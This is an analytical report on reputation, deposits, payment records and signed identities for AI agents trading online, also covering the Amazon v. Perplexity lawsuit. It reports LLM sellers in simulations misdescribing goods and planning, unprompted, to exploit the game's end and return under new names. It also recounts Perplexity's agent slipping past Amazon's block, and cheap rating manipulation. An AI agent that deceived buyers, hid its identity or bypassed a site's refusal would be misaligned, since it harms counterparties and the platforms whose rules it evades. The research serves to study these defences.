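Reputation can solve Akerlof's problem if buyers know which sellers have sold bad cars. On the internet, though, a cheat can abandon a name with a bad record and start again under a new one, or run many names at once in a Sybil attack. The computer scientist John Douceur described that attack in 2002 and concluded that it is almost always possible in practice without a central authority to vouch for identities.

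Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyzed how free name changes harm everyone else. In their model, players meet in random pairs and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 points, and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can look up what each name did in earlier rounds. After each round, some players leave and the same number of new ones arrive.

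If names are permanent, players can punish a cheater in the next round and cooperate with everyone else, including newcomers. Cheating then gains a player 1 extra point now but loses them more later. If new names are free, a player can cheat, collect 2 points, change names and be treated like any other newcomer.

Players can prevent this by putting newcomers at a disadvantage. In a simple version, established players cheat each newcomer, who has to accept it to build a record. A player who cheats and then changes names gains 1 point in the first round but loses 2 in the next, getting −1 instead of 1 as a newcomer facing an established player. Keeping the old name is better for anyone with at least an even chance of staying for another round.

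Honest newcomers lose those 2 points too. The established player gains only 1 point, so the pair loses 1 point overall. If one player in ten is new each round, the dues leave total points roughly 9% lower than under full cooperation.

Friedman and Resnick also considered gentler rules, such as distrusting newcomers only after an established player has cheated. This works in theory, but a single malicious player or mistyped move brings the distrust back. They proved that in a large group with a small, lasting chance of such mistakes, no stable set of strategies achieves much more cooperation than distrusting all newcomers. A purchasing agent that is wary of every unknown seller may therefore be acting sensibly, even though this hurts honest new sellers.

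An entry fee for each new name would let players trust newcomers at once, but it would shut out people who expect to gain less than the fee. Friedman and Resnick proposed giving each person one free identifier for each setting, such as a group of related forums. An issuer ensures nobody gets a second one, and cryptography keeps the identifier separate from the person's real name. Someone who ruins their reputation cannot start over with a new identifier, and an honest member of an AIDS support group can still stay anonymous.

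For AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the principal, because anyone can start another agent. It would also have to be hard to sell or lend. If each company could have one, a cheat could register more companies, as Ian Carroll did in Kentucky for $100. The issuer would also become a gatekeeper, because it would have to decide who counts as a separate person.

### One cheat with nine names

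*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) put language models into a used-car market much like Akerlof's and let one dishonest trader use several names. Twelve sellers offered cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. The cars ranged from poor to mint condition, with typical prices from $2,500 to $50,000. In each round, a buyer saw up to five listings, each with a description, a price and the seller's reputation, and could buy at most one car. The buyer learned the car's true condition after paying and could then vote the seller up or down. A seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among its last ten.

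The cheat sold only cars in poor condition, described them as better, and varied the writing style so that the listings didn't look alike. When a name's reputation fell below 0.3, the cheat replaced it with a new one that started at 0.8.

| Cheat's names, out of 12 sellers | Cheat's share of revenue | Bids per round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Under 5% | About 10 |
| 9 | 10–17% | About 6 |

The buyers, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, did fairly well without special instructions. When the cheat used nine names, it controlled three quarters of the sellers but took at most 17% of the revenue. The buyers could have done better, because honest sellers had nearly perfect reputation scores, while the scores of the cheat's names fell to between 0.4 and 0.5.

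Every seller started with a reputation of 0.8. A buyer that refused sellers below 0.7 would therefore have avoided the cheat's old name once its record turned bad, but not the new name that replaced it. Refusing sellers below 0.9 would have excluded the new names too, but if every buyer had applied that rule from the beginning, no seller could have made a first sale. Karten and colleagues did not test a lower starting reputation, which would have made new names less useful to the cheat but also made it harder for honest newcomers to sell.

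### Did caution cost honest sellers?

The fall from ten bids to six resembles Akerlof's shrinking market, but the number of honest sellers also fell, from nine to three. If bids divided roughly as revenue did, each honest seller received about one bid a round when the cheat had three names and nearly two when it had nine, so the fall in bids doesn't show that individual honest sellers lost business.

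Karten and colleagues then gave buyers a more sceptical prompt, which listed typical prices for each condition and included a warning that some sellers misdescribed their cars. It also included instructions to weigh each description against the seller's reputation and the buyer's own past purchases, and to pass if nothing was good value. With six dishonest names and Gemini buyers, the prompt cut the cheat's share of revenue by roughly 30%, and buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. The number of bids stayed about the same, so honest sellers probably lost little business and may have won some of the cheat's sales.

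The researchers also trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, to be a better buyer. They rewarded it for detecting the cheat's listings, getting good value and keeping the market healthy. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, although the training increased the number of dishonest names from three to about seven. It bought from the cheat 11% of the time.

The trained model's rate of buying from honest sellers varied between 17% and 33%. Karten and colleagues conclude that it was cautious but still took part in the market. The rate is hard to interpret because a buyer could buy only one car a round, so even one that trusted every seller would have passed over most honest listings. Counting the false refusals would require comparing the model with a buyer that knew which sellers were honest. The reward also penalised false refusals only indirectly, through missed bargains and a less healthy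 market.

### Deposits that a cheat forfeits

A seller that cheats loses its deposit even if it then takes a new name, because it puts up the money before the sale. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested deposits in a simulated market where GPT-4o ran both the buyers and the sellers.

The researchers asked sellers about their plans in a version of the game with reputations but no deposits. Without being told to, every seller planned to exploit the end of the game, when bad ratings would no longer matter, and in 63% of cases the seller also planned to return under a new identity.

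In this market, a seller earned $4 on a high-quality product described honestly and $6 on a low-quality one passed off as high-quality. In the version with deposits, a seller could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A deceived buyer could pay $1 to challenge the sale and would receive the $8, which turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. If buyers challenge a fraction c of false claims, cheating earns 6 − 8c dollars on average. Honesty earns more when c is above one quarter, so deposits can deter cheating even if most deceived buyers never challenge the sale.

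Deposits reduced counterfeit sales from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, while total sales rose from 357 to 462 and both sides made more money. When the researchers told sellers that they were in a price war, deposits reduced counterfeit sales only from 9.8 per run to 8.0. Each average comes from only five runs, and the counterfeit figures varied widely between runs.

The simulation also made disputes unrealistically easy to settle. It always revealed a product's true quality after the sale, so an honest seller never lost a deposit to a false complaint. In a real sale, if Norfield says it posted the brake pads and the workshop says they never arrived, somebody has to decide whom to believe. Deposits were optional, so a cheat could offer goods without putting one up. Buyers would have to refuse sellers without deposits to protect themselves fully, and an honest seller short of cash would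 then be no better off than one without a credential.

### How x402 payments work

Web servers have long had a standard code, 402, that means "Payment Required", but they rarely used it. The x402 protocol uses it to let software buy things without an account or a checkout page:

1. An agent asks a service for something, such as a weather forecast.
2. The service replies with code 402 and a price.
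3. The agent signs a payment for that amount and repeats the request.
4. An intermediary called a facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and pays the network's fee.
5. The service sends the forecast.

Agents mostly pay in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) covers 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million in total, from 157 days between March and August 2026. The median payment was one cent.

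The service doesn't need to know who the buyer is, because the payment comes with the request. The buyer has less protection, since it pays before it can judge the answer and has no card issuer to ask for a refund. When only a cent is at stake, an identity check could easily cost more than the fraud it prevents. The risk is greater for an agent that makes thousands of purchases or acts on a false answer.

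This market is much smaller than the number of payments suggests. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, one of the blockchains that carry them, over 280 days to June 2026. It found that 21% were provably circular, for example because a wallet was paying itself, and another 64% stayed within groups of linked wallets. Three wallets together made 27 million payments to themselves, almost all in November 2025.

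Of the $44.1 million that changed hands, the researchers could trace only $187,861 from apparently unconnected buyers to services in the main public catalogue. But independent trade could total as much as $20.3 million, because many sellers are not in the catalogue and some linked wallets may belong to real customers of the same platform.

Circular payments cost almost nothing when the facilitator pays the network fee, and they can be worth making because public indexes rank services by number of payments. On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator on Base began charging for each payment, and volume fell sharply. Some of the groups behind the circular payments also wound down that month, so the charge may not explain the whole fall. The fall is still some evidence for Friedman and Resnick's point that a fee can discourage disposable identities.

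### Ratings for a quarter of a cent

An agent can also look up a seller's ratings. ERC-8004, the set of blockchain registries for agents, lets any account rate any agent that it doesn't own or operate. A dishonest seller can get around this restriction by opening another account and using it to rate its own agent.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* studied ERC-8004 ratings and found that the median network fee for adding one rating on Base was $0.0027. For the median agent, one extra rating of 100 was enough to lift the average score to 90, so $0.0027 is the cost of changing a typical agent's mean score. The paper recommends median scores because they are harder to change: a cheat has to supply about half of all the ratings. Ramji and colleagues warn that manipulating a "median reputation" costs just $0.0027, and they use the figure to argue against ranking sellers by their payments, although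 it was measured for ratings.

The attack is cheap partly because agents have so few ratings, an average of 4.3 each on Base. Even if an agent had ten ratings averaging 80, a cheat could raise the average to 90 with ten new ratings of 100, which would cost less than three cents. The registry also doesn't limit scores to 100, so one extreme rating can distort any average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

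The researchers flagged 90.6% of reviewers on Base as probable fakes because their first funds came from a shared source. Without those reviewers, 86.8% of rated agents would have no ratings left. These figures may overstate the fraud, since a legitimate platform can fund all its customers' wallets from one account, as Ling and colleagues point out. But more than 99% of ratings on Base came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task, so a buyer could not easily check even the sincere ones.

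*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends that each rating refer to a real transaction, such as an x402 payment. A cheat could still pay their own service and then praise it, unless the payment also had to go to someone they don't control.

### Trust that starts with the buyer's own payments

Anduin, the rating system that Ramji and colleagues designed, applies this principle. It ignores reviews and rates a seller separately for each buyer, starting from the sellers that the buyer already pays.

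Suppose Norfield sells look-ups in its parts catalogue through x402, and the workshop's agent has never used them. Over the past 90 days, the agent has paid $4 to another service, Partsline. A garage's agent has paid $8 to Partsline and $8 to Norfield.

```
workshop --$4--> Partsline <--$8-- garage --$8--> Norfield
```

Anduin treats each payment as a pipe whose width is the amount paid. The narrowest pipe between the workshop and Norfield is $4 wide, so the workshop sees a rating of 4 for Norfield. The garage's payments to Norfield count toward that rating only because the garage also pays a seller that the workshop uses.

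Suppose a cheat creates a thousand fake buyers, and each pays $100 to the cheat's own service. The cheat keeps the money and loses only the fees. None of the fake buyers has paid Partsline, so no pipe connects them to the workshop, and the cheat's rating is zero. To raise that rating to 4, the fake buyers would have to pay Partsline a total of $4, which the cheat would not get back. Ramji and colleagues prove that a cheat's rating cannot exceed what the cheat has spent at other people's services, however many fake buyers there are.

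This basic version often produces ties, because no seller's rating can exceed the total the buyer has spent. A more generous version, which keeps the limit on cheats, counts the workshop's $4 once for every buyer that links the two sellers. If a second garage had paid Partsline and Norfield $1 each, the workshop's pipe would widen to $8 and Norfield's rating would rise to 8.

### The cost of manipulation

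Ramji and colleagues tested the generous version on 813 buyers who paid a new seller in the 30 days after 21 June 2026, each with an average of 381 sellers to choose from. Anduin put the chosen seller first in about 23% of cases. The usual similarity rule, which counts how many buyers who share a seller with this buyer have also paid the candidate, did just as well. Ranking sellers by popularity put the chosen seller first in 3.7% of cases.

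Anduin's advantage is that it costs more to manipulate. The table shows how much a cheat would have to spend to rank first for different groups of these buyers.

| Buyers targeted | Their spending over 90 days | Cost under the similarity rule | Cost under Anduin | Anduin cost as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest buyer | $12,612 | $1.86 | $291 | 2.3% |
| Top 79 | $37,566 | $53 | $5,490 | 14.6% |
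| All 813 | $41,331 | $358 | $8,259 | 20.0% |

Manipulating the similarity rule for all 813 buyers costs a cheat 0.9% of the buyers' spending, and manipulating Anduin costs about 23 times as much. But the largest buyer is a much better target than the 20% figure suggests. A cheat who spent $291 and then diverted more than 2.3% of that buyer's spending over the next 90 days would make a profit. Getting into every buyer's top five would cost $1,661, or 4% of the buyers' spending, which matters if agents compare several sellers before choosing.

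The proof also assumes that the buyer doesn't already pay for any service the cheat runs. A cheat could offer a cheap, honest service first, just as the developer of postmark-mcp published a working email tool before adding the malicious line. Once the workshop had paid for that service, the cheat's fake buyers could pay for it too, and the cheat would keep their money. Anduin would then give the cheat's next service a high rating, and the cheat would have spent little more than the fees.

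A payment is also weak evidence of satisfaction. In the data, 51% of buyer–seller pairs had made only one payment, and some of those buyers may have stopped because the service was bad. Anduin still counts their payments in the seller's favour. Its accuracy score likewise measures whether Anduin predicted the buyer's choice, not whether the buyer was pleased with it. Counting the days on which a buyer paid a seller would reward repeat custom, and doing so raised the share of correct first choices to 25.5%. Ramji and colleagues left this count out of their main cost comparison because they could not put a price on the time a cheat would have to wait.

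Ling and colleagues found that payments within linked groups of wallets made up most of the traffic on Base. Ramji and colleagues removed wallets' payments to themselves but did not describe removing payments within linked groups, so their data may still include them. Anduin also needs sellers to have buyers in common, and among the 40 largest sellers that Ling and colleagues examined, the typical pair had none. The 813 test buyers were evidently better connected, but they were only 0.6% of the buyers active in the 90-day period. Most of the others bought nothing in the following month.

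The four authors worked at Circle Research, part of the company that issues USDC. Circle benefits when agents buy from strangers in USDC, and more agents will do so if payment records can replace identity checks. This doesn't make the results wrong, and other researchers can examine the payments on public blockchains. But the same team designed the system and chose the attacks to test it against, so an independent team might find cheaper ones.

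### New sellers and first-time buyers

Anduin's ratings start from a buyer's own payments, so it cannot rate anything for a buyer that has never paid anyone. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers begin with a list of approved services. Whoever writes that list becomes a gatekeeper, with the most influence over the buyers that know least. That influence should fade fairly quickly, since Anduin can start producing ratings after one payment.

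A new seller has no rating until a buyer with the right connections buys from it without one. The test did not measure how long that takes, because it included only sellers that at least two buyers had already paid. If every agent bought only from rated sellers, no new seller could make a first sale.

Low prices make this problem easier to solve. The workshop's agent could spend 50 cents a month on 50 one-cent look-ups from unrated services, comparing each answer with one it already knows. A new seller could also offer free samples, which would be a mild form of the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model. Neither approach would work for a seller whose smallest order is £90.

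### When a deposit can replace a name

For cheap services whose quality a buyer can judge at once, reputation and small purchases can largely replace identity checks. A seller that returns bad data loses the customer after a few cents, and knowing its legal name would add little. Reputation works less well when a seller can make more from one dishonest sale than its reputation is worth. In the used-car simulation, dishonest sellers could sell a car worth a few thousand dollars for tens of thousands, then start again under a new name.

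A deposit can cover that gap if it is large enough. Suppose Norfield would make £20 by filling the workshop's £90 order honestly, but £90 by keeping the money and sending nothing. Cheating would earn it £70 more. If four in five cheated buyers win their claims, the deposit has to be more than £87.50, almost the full price of the order, to make honesty the better choice.

Some losses, such as the theft of the workshop's customer records, are too large or too uncertain for any practical deposit to cover. The workshop should give a stranger's agent access to those records only if it knows whom it could sue. It can still buy one-cent look-ups from an anonymous seller.

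## Signed web agents: Cloudflare's list of recognised agents

An x402 service can answer an anonymous agent because the agent pays for each request. Most websites let visitors read for free, so a badly behaved agent can cost them money by requesting thousands of pages. Web Bot Auth lets agents sign their requests so that a site can recognise them when they return. Anyone with a website can publish a key for Web Bot Auth. But Cloudflare, whose network stands between visitors and more than a fifth of the web, recognises only the agents it has approved.

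### Why names and addresses were not enough

A web request can carry a user-agent header, a line of text that gives a name for the program making the request. A crawler might send the name MyBotCrawler/1.1, but any other program can send the same name. Agents that operate a Chrome browser often send Chrome's name, partly so that pages display properly, and then look like ordinary visitors.

Sites therefore also compared visitors' internet addresses with lists that crawler operators published. Cloudflare, which proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025, called this method brittle because unrelated services can share an address and addresses change. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but Meunier and Major (2026) warn in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the current draft of the standard, that this is expensive and that the block may have a bad reputation from its previous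 use. A signature avoids these problems because the check does not depend on the address a request comes from.

### One signed request

Suppose the workshop's agent visits Norfield's website at 10:00 UTC on 5 December 2026 to look up the price of brake pads. The workshop owns workshop.example and has put its agent's public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed place on that site. The agent sends this request, in which the key's fingerprint and the signature are shortened:

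```
GET /brake-pads HTTP/1.1
Host: norfield.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://workshop.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796464800; expires=1796464860;
    keyid="NFcW..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:d8Qk...:
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The site that holds the workshop's key directory |
| "@authority" and "signature-agent" | The signed fields: the name of the site the agent is visiting, and the line above |
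| created, expires | When the signature starts and stops being valid, in seconds since 1970 (here, one minute apart) |
| keyid | A fingerprint of the public key |
| tag | A label that marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature |
| Signature | The signature itself |

Norfield's server makes the following check:

1. It fetches the key directory from workshop.example over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy.
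2. It finds the key that matches the fingerprint.
3. It uses that key to check the signature, and confirms that the signature has not expired.
4. If everything matches, it treats the request as coming from workshop.example and applies whatever rule it has for that name.

The check fails if a fraudster writes workshop.example in the header, because the fraudster cannot add a key to the workshop's directory. This is stricter than A2A, where a card can carry Norfield's name and link to a key on somebody else's site.

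The signature in this example covers very little of the request. Anyone who obtained a copy could reuse it at Norfield until it expired, to request any page or even place an order. An agent can prevent this by also signing the page address and a fingerprint of the request's contents, but the draft does not require either. It recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

A stolen key is a longer-lasting problem because the draft provides no way to revoke it. The workshop can delete the key from its directory, but sites will keep accepting it until they refresh their copies of the directory. The draft's sample directory lets sites keep a copy for a day.

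### A standard still in draft

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on Web Bot Auth on 23 October 2025. The charter in IETF's *WG Action* (2025) set a target of April 2026 for submitting the signature method for approval. Less than two weeks later, the group's members were disputing what problem it should solve. According to IETF minutes (2025), the chairs skipped the detailed proposals and returned to basic questions.

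One participant, Daniel Gillmor, feared that the result would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Another, Alissa Cooper, asked whether site operators cared about a bot's identity or only its behaviour. John Levine thought the problem was very similar to spam, where reputation systems had taken three decades to develop and were still imperfect.

The group missed its April date. It adopted the signature draft as its own working document on 1 September 2026, according to the history page of IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The July agenda from the IETF (2026) had scheduled 40 minutes each for that draft and a rival, anonymous method.

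Companies have started using the protocol before its standard is final. OpenAI was already signing its Operator agent's requests in May 2025, and Visa, Shopify and the web hosting company Vercel have also implemented it.

### Getting onto Cloudflare's list

Cloudflare filters unwanted traffic for the websites that use its network. In 2026, these made up more than 20% of the web and 36% of the world's most-visited sites, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*.

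Lee's *The age of agents* announced Cloudflare's "signed agents" category in August 2025. The category was for agents that take direction from individual users, follow Cloudflare's policy and run on a platform that signs their requests. The first members were ChatGPT agent; Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block; and Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which rent out remote browsers for agents. Cloudflare's own remote browser service, Browser Rendering, joined the same day.

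Cloudflare's current policy, *Verified bots*, covers both crawlers and agents. An operator must identify its traffic honestly, by signature or one of the older methods. Its agent must also limit its requests to a reasonable number and obey robots.txt, the file where a site lists what automated visitors may fetch. Cloudflare can remove a service if its traffic does not match its stated purpose or if it has unpatched security flaws.

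To apply with a signature, the workshop would publish its key directory, enter the directory's address in a form on Cloudflare's website, and wait for a decision. If Cloudflare rejected the application, the status page would not show why, and the workshop would have to ask the support staff.

Meunier and Major designed the protocol to work without any prior relationship between agent and site, but Cloudflare's version requires one. According to *Web Bot Auth*, Cloudflare's guide for operators, updated in August 2026, the company's test page replies "unauthorised" to a correctly formatted request if its key is unregistered. The guide also states that Cloudflare rejects the newer form of the Signature-Agent line, which the September draft makes compulsory. The example request above follows the draft, so it would fail Cloudflare's check even if the workshop had registered. The workshop would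 have to send the older form instead.

### What happens to agents outside the list

For years, Cloudflare's default bot settings exempted verified bots on every plan. Unlisted agents had no such exemption, so a site with bot blocking turned on could stop an agent its owner had never considered. Cloudflare's public documentation does not make clear how often this happens to an agent that makes only a few requests.

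Site owners can now set separate rules for search crawlers, user-directed agents and crawlers that collect AI training data, so they can block recognised agents too. Since mid-2025, Cloudflare has blocked training crawlers by default on new domains, but that default does not cover agents fetching pages for users.

Bots made 35.5% of web requests in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data. Cloudflare does not appear to have published the share of requests that carry a signature, or the number of unlisted agents its settings block. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can estimate how often it blocks legitimate agents.

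### An open standard and a private list

Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, praised the signatures but objected that agents gain wide acceptance by getting onto a list that Cloudflare alone controls, which puts new and specialised agents at a disadvantage. Nemethi accepted that vetting is useful quality control for Cloudflare's customers, but described it as gatekeeping for everybody else.

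Hogg and Hwang (2025) made a similar complaint in *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* in July 2025, before the signed agents category existed. Writing about Cloudflare's one-click blocking of AI crawlers, they worried that the company could add a partner's rival to the block list. They wrote that Cloudflare had 82% of the market for software that protects sites from bots and floods of traffic. They also described this as 82% of the web, which cannot be right if only about a fifth of sites use Cloudflare.

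Cloudflare has a conflict of interest. Its Browser Rendering product competes with Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which both need Cloudflare's recognition to reach many of the sites their customers want. Weiss and colleagues add that nearly 80% of leading AI companies are Cloudflare customers, so both the websites that control access and the AI companies that seek it pay Cloudflare. None of this is evidence that Cloudflare has abused its position, and it admitted both competitors to its list on the first day.

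Small sites need someone else to vet agents for them, because anyone can generate a key and register a domain. Norfield, for example, has no staff to investigate each new name in its logs. Norfield can change its settings or leave Cloudflare, but the workshop can reach Norfield's site only through the network Norfield picked.

### A registry that anyone can publish

Cloudflare's main answer, *Beyond IP lists* (2025), came two months after Nemethi's article. It proposed that anyone could publish a registry, a text file of addresses where agents keep their keys. For example, a university could list research crawlers, and a trade association could list purchasing agents. Norfield could import both lists, much as site owners already import lists of internet addresses to block.

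Cloudflare said it wanted to avoid locking in its customers or small sites. It also needed a way to collect large numbers of keys, because Amazon wanted each customer of its remote browser service, AgentCore Browser, to sign with its own key.

Cloudflare publishes its own registry through Radar, its public statistics service. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), a draft registry format updated in June 2026, lets operators add contact details and the purpose of their agents, as the October proposal did. The draft was still an individual proposal, written by two Cloudflare employees and one Amazon employee. It is unclear how many sites rely on a list from anyone other than Cloudflare.

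The proposal helps a site that checks signatures itself, because the site can use several lists and ignore Cloudflare's. It does less for an agent that wants to reach Cloudflare's customers. In August 2026, ten months after the proposal, Cloudflare still told operators in its guide to register with the company. If customers could import an outside list and have Cloudflare's filters honour it, an agent that Cloudflare had rejected could apply to another list instead.

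### Agents that look like their users

Some agents run inside the user's own browser, for example as an extension, and share its internet address and logins. If such an agent clicks at a human pace and does not sign its requests, the site may be unable to tell it from the user. The working group's charter covers only bots that choose to identify themselves, which excludes this problem.

People do not sign their requests, and neither do most bots. Meunier and Major warn that a site learns nothing about a visitor from a missing signature, and that the draft gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. In practice, a site that refuses unsigned agents is refusing unsigned visitors that seem automated, based on signs such as many requests in quick succession. This will probably catch a scraper that copies a whole catalogue but miss an agent that checks three prices a day.

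As in Loosemore's scheme, agents have good reason not to sign if sites treat declared agents worse than people. A site owner who wants agents to identify themselves has to treat them at least as well as agents that stay hidden. Amazon and Perplexity are disputing whether a site may legally forbid an agent that its own user has sent.

An agent can also have an honest reason to stay hidden. At the IETF meeting, Gillmor gave the example of a bot from Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, that checks what price a shop shows to an anonymous person. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it a different price. Norfield could likewise charge more if it recognised the workshop's agent and knew that the workshop usually buys without comparing prices.

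### One signature for many users

A remote browser company may sign the requests of thousands of customers with a single key. If one customer uses the service to test stolen passwords on a site, the site receives a valid signature from a recognised company. Unless the site has another way to tell customers apart, it can block that one only by blocking them all. Cloudflare labels such services "intermediaries" and warns site owners that trusting the company does not mean trusting everyone who uses it.

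Cloudflare is experimenting with an extra header that names the business behind a request. Amazon's plan for separate keys would also let sites distinguish between business customers, but not between individual people. Under the IETF draft, a remote browser and the agent controlling it can both sign the same request. The two signatures show that both handled the request, but not that the agent's principal authorised it.

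An agent with its own key can still follow hidden instructions on a web page and misbehave under its real name. The site can then complain to the operator or block it. But Meunier and Major do not try to stop a blocked operator from returning under a new address, so a site cannot rely on the signature to keep out a determined cheat.

### Recognition for a small or open-source agent

The workshop can generate a key for free and already has a website for the directory, so its main burdens are the setup and the uncertain wait for approval. Cloudflare's older *Verified Bots Policy* also required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, so that the bot would show up in Cloudflare's traffic samples. An agent making 40 requests a day could not have qualified. The current policy page lists no minimum.

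An agent on someone's laptop may have no website at all. Singh (2026), in *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth*, proposes that an independent organisation publish keys for many small operators, and compares this with the existing options:

| | Operator's own website | Hosting platform | Shared directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the private key | Operator | Platform | Operator |
| Can the agent keep its identity if it moves? | Yes | No | Yes |
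| Work for the operator | High | None | Low |
| Who is accountable to the site | Operator | Platform | Directory, and the operator through it |

Singh works on a shared key directory and so has a stake in the idea, but it addresses a real problem. An agent that relies on its platform's signature loses its recognised identity when it changes platform. However, at least one large verifier treats all the keys in a directory as a single agent, so one dishonest user could get everyone in the directory blocked. Singh's remedy is to give each operator a separate subdomain, which works with existing software.

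Goose's place in the first group shows that an open-source agent can get recognition, at least with a company like Block behind it. But the developers of an open-source agent cannot put a private key in its public code, because anyone could then sign as the agent. Each user needs a separate key or has to send requests through a service that signs them. Separate keys mean many small applications to Cloudflare, and a signing service can see what its users are doing.

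### Recognition without a name

Signing has a privacy cost even when recognition is free, because a site can connect all the visits made under one name. An agent that will not identify itself cannot qualify under Cloudflare's policy. The rival method on the IETF's July agenda, Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, would let such an agent prove that somebody has vetted it:

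1. An organisation called an anchor checks the agent's operator and issues a signed endorsement. The anchor might require a registered company, a domain name or a payment of $100.
2. At a new site, the agent uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the site that the agent holds an endorsement without revealing which one.
3. The site, or a service acting for it, issues a credential that allows a set number of requests.
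4. The agent uses that credential on later visits. The site can enforce the limit but cannot connect the visits to one another.

The proof also includes a code that stays the same for each endorsement at a given site during a set period, so an agent cannot use one endorsement to collect several credentials there. This resembles Friedman and Resnick's proposal of one free identifier per person in each setting. It has the same weakness, because a cheat who can cheaply register with an anchor many times gets many credentials.

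Anonymity would also prevent the site from banning one abusive agent while admitting others from the same anchor, or from reviewing what a particular agent had done. Rescorla and Barnes describe their design as an early draft that has not yet had significant security analysis.

The anchors would become gatekeepers, and Cloudflare could be one of them. Cloudflare could refuse to endorse an agent, but it could not single out an endorsed agent and block it at one customer's site. Norfield may need only a limit on requests to protect itself from an agent reading its prices, but if the workshop wants 30 days to pay for its brake pads, Norfield has to know who owes it the money.

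## Amazon against Perplexity: may a platform refuse a user's agent?

When a customer's agent shops in the customer's own Amazon account, Amazon knows who will pay. But it may not know that software is doing the shopping, or have agreed to it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shopped this way without identifying itself. A US appeals court sided with Perplexity in August 2026, but on a narrow point of hacking law. The ruling left open whether an agent needs the platform's permission as well as its user's.

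### How Comet shops

Comet is a web browser that Perplexity released in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does, and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the appeals court's opinion, describes how it works. If the workshop's owner asks it to reorder gloves from Amazon, it goes through these steps:

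1. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the Amazon page in the owner's browser.
2. It sends the screenshot to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers reply with instructions for the next step.
4. The browser follows them and requests the next page from Amazon.

The agent uses the same links, buttons and forms as a person. The technology blog Educated Guesswork points out that it therefore works whether or not the site's owner wants it there. Amazon receives requests from the user's browser, logged in to the user's account, and none directly from Perplexity's servers.

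Perplexity could have used Comet's user-agent header to announce that an agent was active, but chose not to. Smith puts that choice at the core of the dispute and notes that the announcement would have let Amazon block the Assistant. Perplexity therefore had a strong commercial reason not to announce the agent, whatever it thought about openness.

### From "Buy with Pro" to a lawsuit

The two companies had argued about agents before. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) traces the dispute to November 2024, when a Perplexity service called "Buy with Pro" placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected, partly because customers might have had trouble returning goods. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies agreed on terms.

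Comet works differently because each customer uses their own account, so Amazon knows whose order it is. But Amazon had not agreed to this either. In August 2025 Amazon found the agent in its store, apparently under Chrome's name, and asked Perplexity to identify the agent. On 19 August Amazon put up a technical barrier, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity deliberately changed the agent's user-agent header to do so.

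Perplexity answered that its agent does only what the user asks. It told reporters that customers' login details stay on their own devices, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, called the lawsuit bullying. The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent* quotes his view that agents "should have all the same rights and responsibilities as real human users". But equal treatment alone would not settle the dispute, because a human user who ignored a shop's request to leave would not have a strong case either.

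### Whose permission counts?

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | Amazon sues Perplexity in California |
| 9 March 2026 | Judge Maxine Chesney orders Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' accounts, but delays the order for a week |
| By 17 March 2026 | The appeals court puts the order on hold |
| 4 August 2026 | The appeals court cancels the order |
| 10 September 2026 | The appeals court turns down Amazon's request to reconsider |
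| 21 September 2026 | News outlets report Amazon's amended complaint |

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Chesney's order was a preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant before trial if the party asking for it is likely to win. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

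Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Chesney followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social media contacts in one place. With its users' consent, it had promotional messages sent to their Facebook friends, and it continued after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. The appeals court held it liable in 2016. On that reasoning, a user's permission is not enough once the platform has refused.

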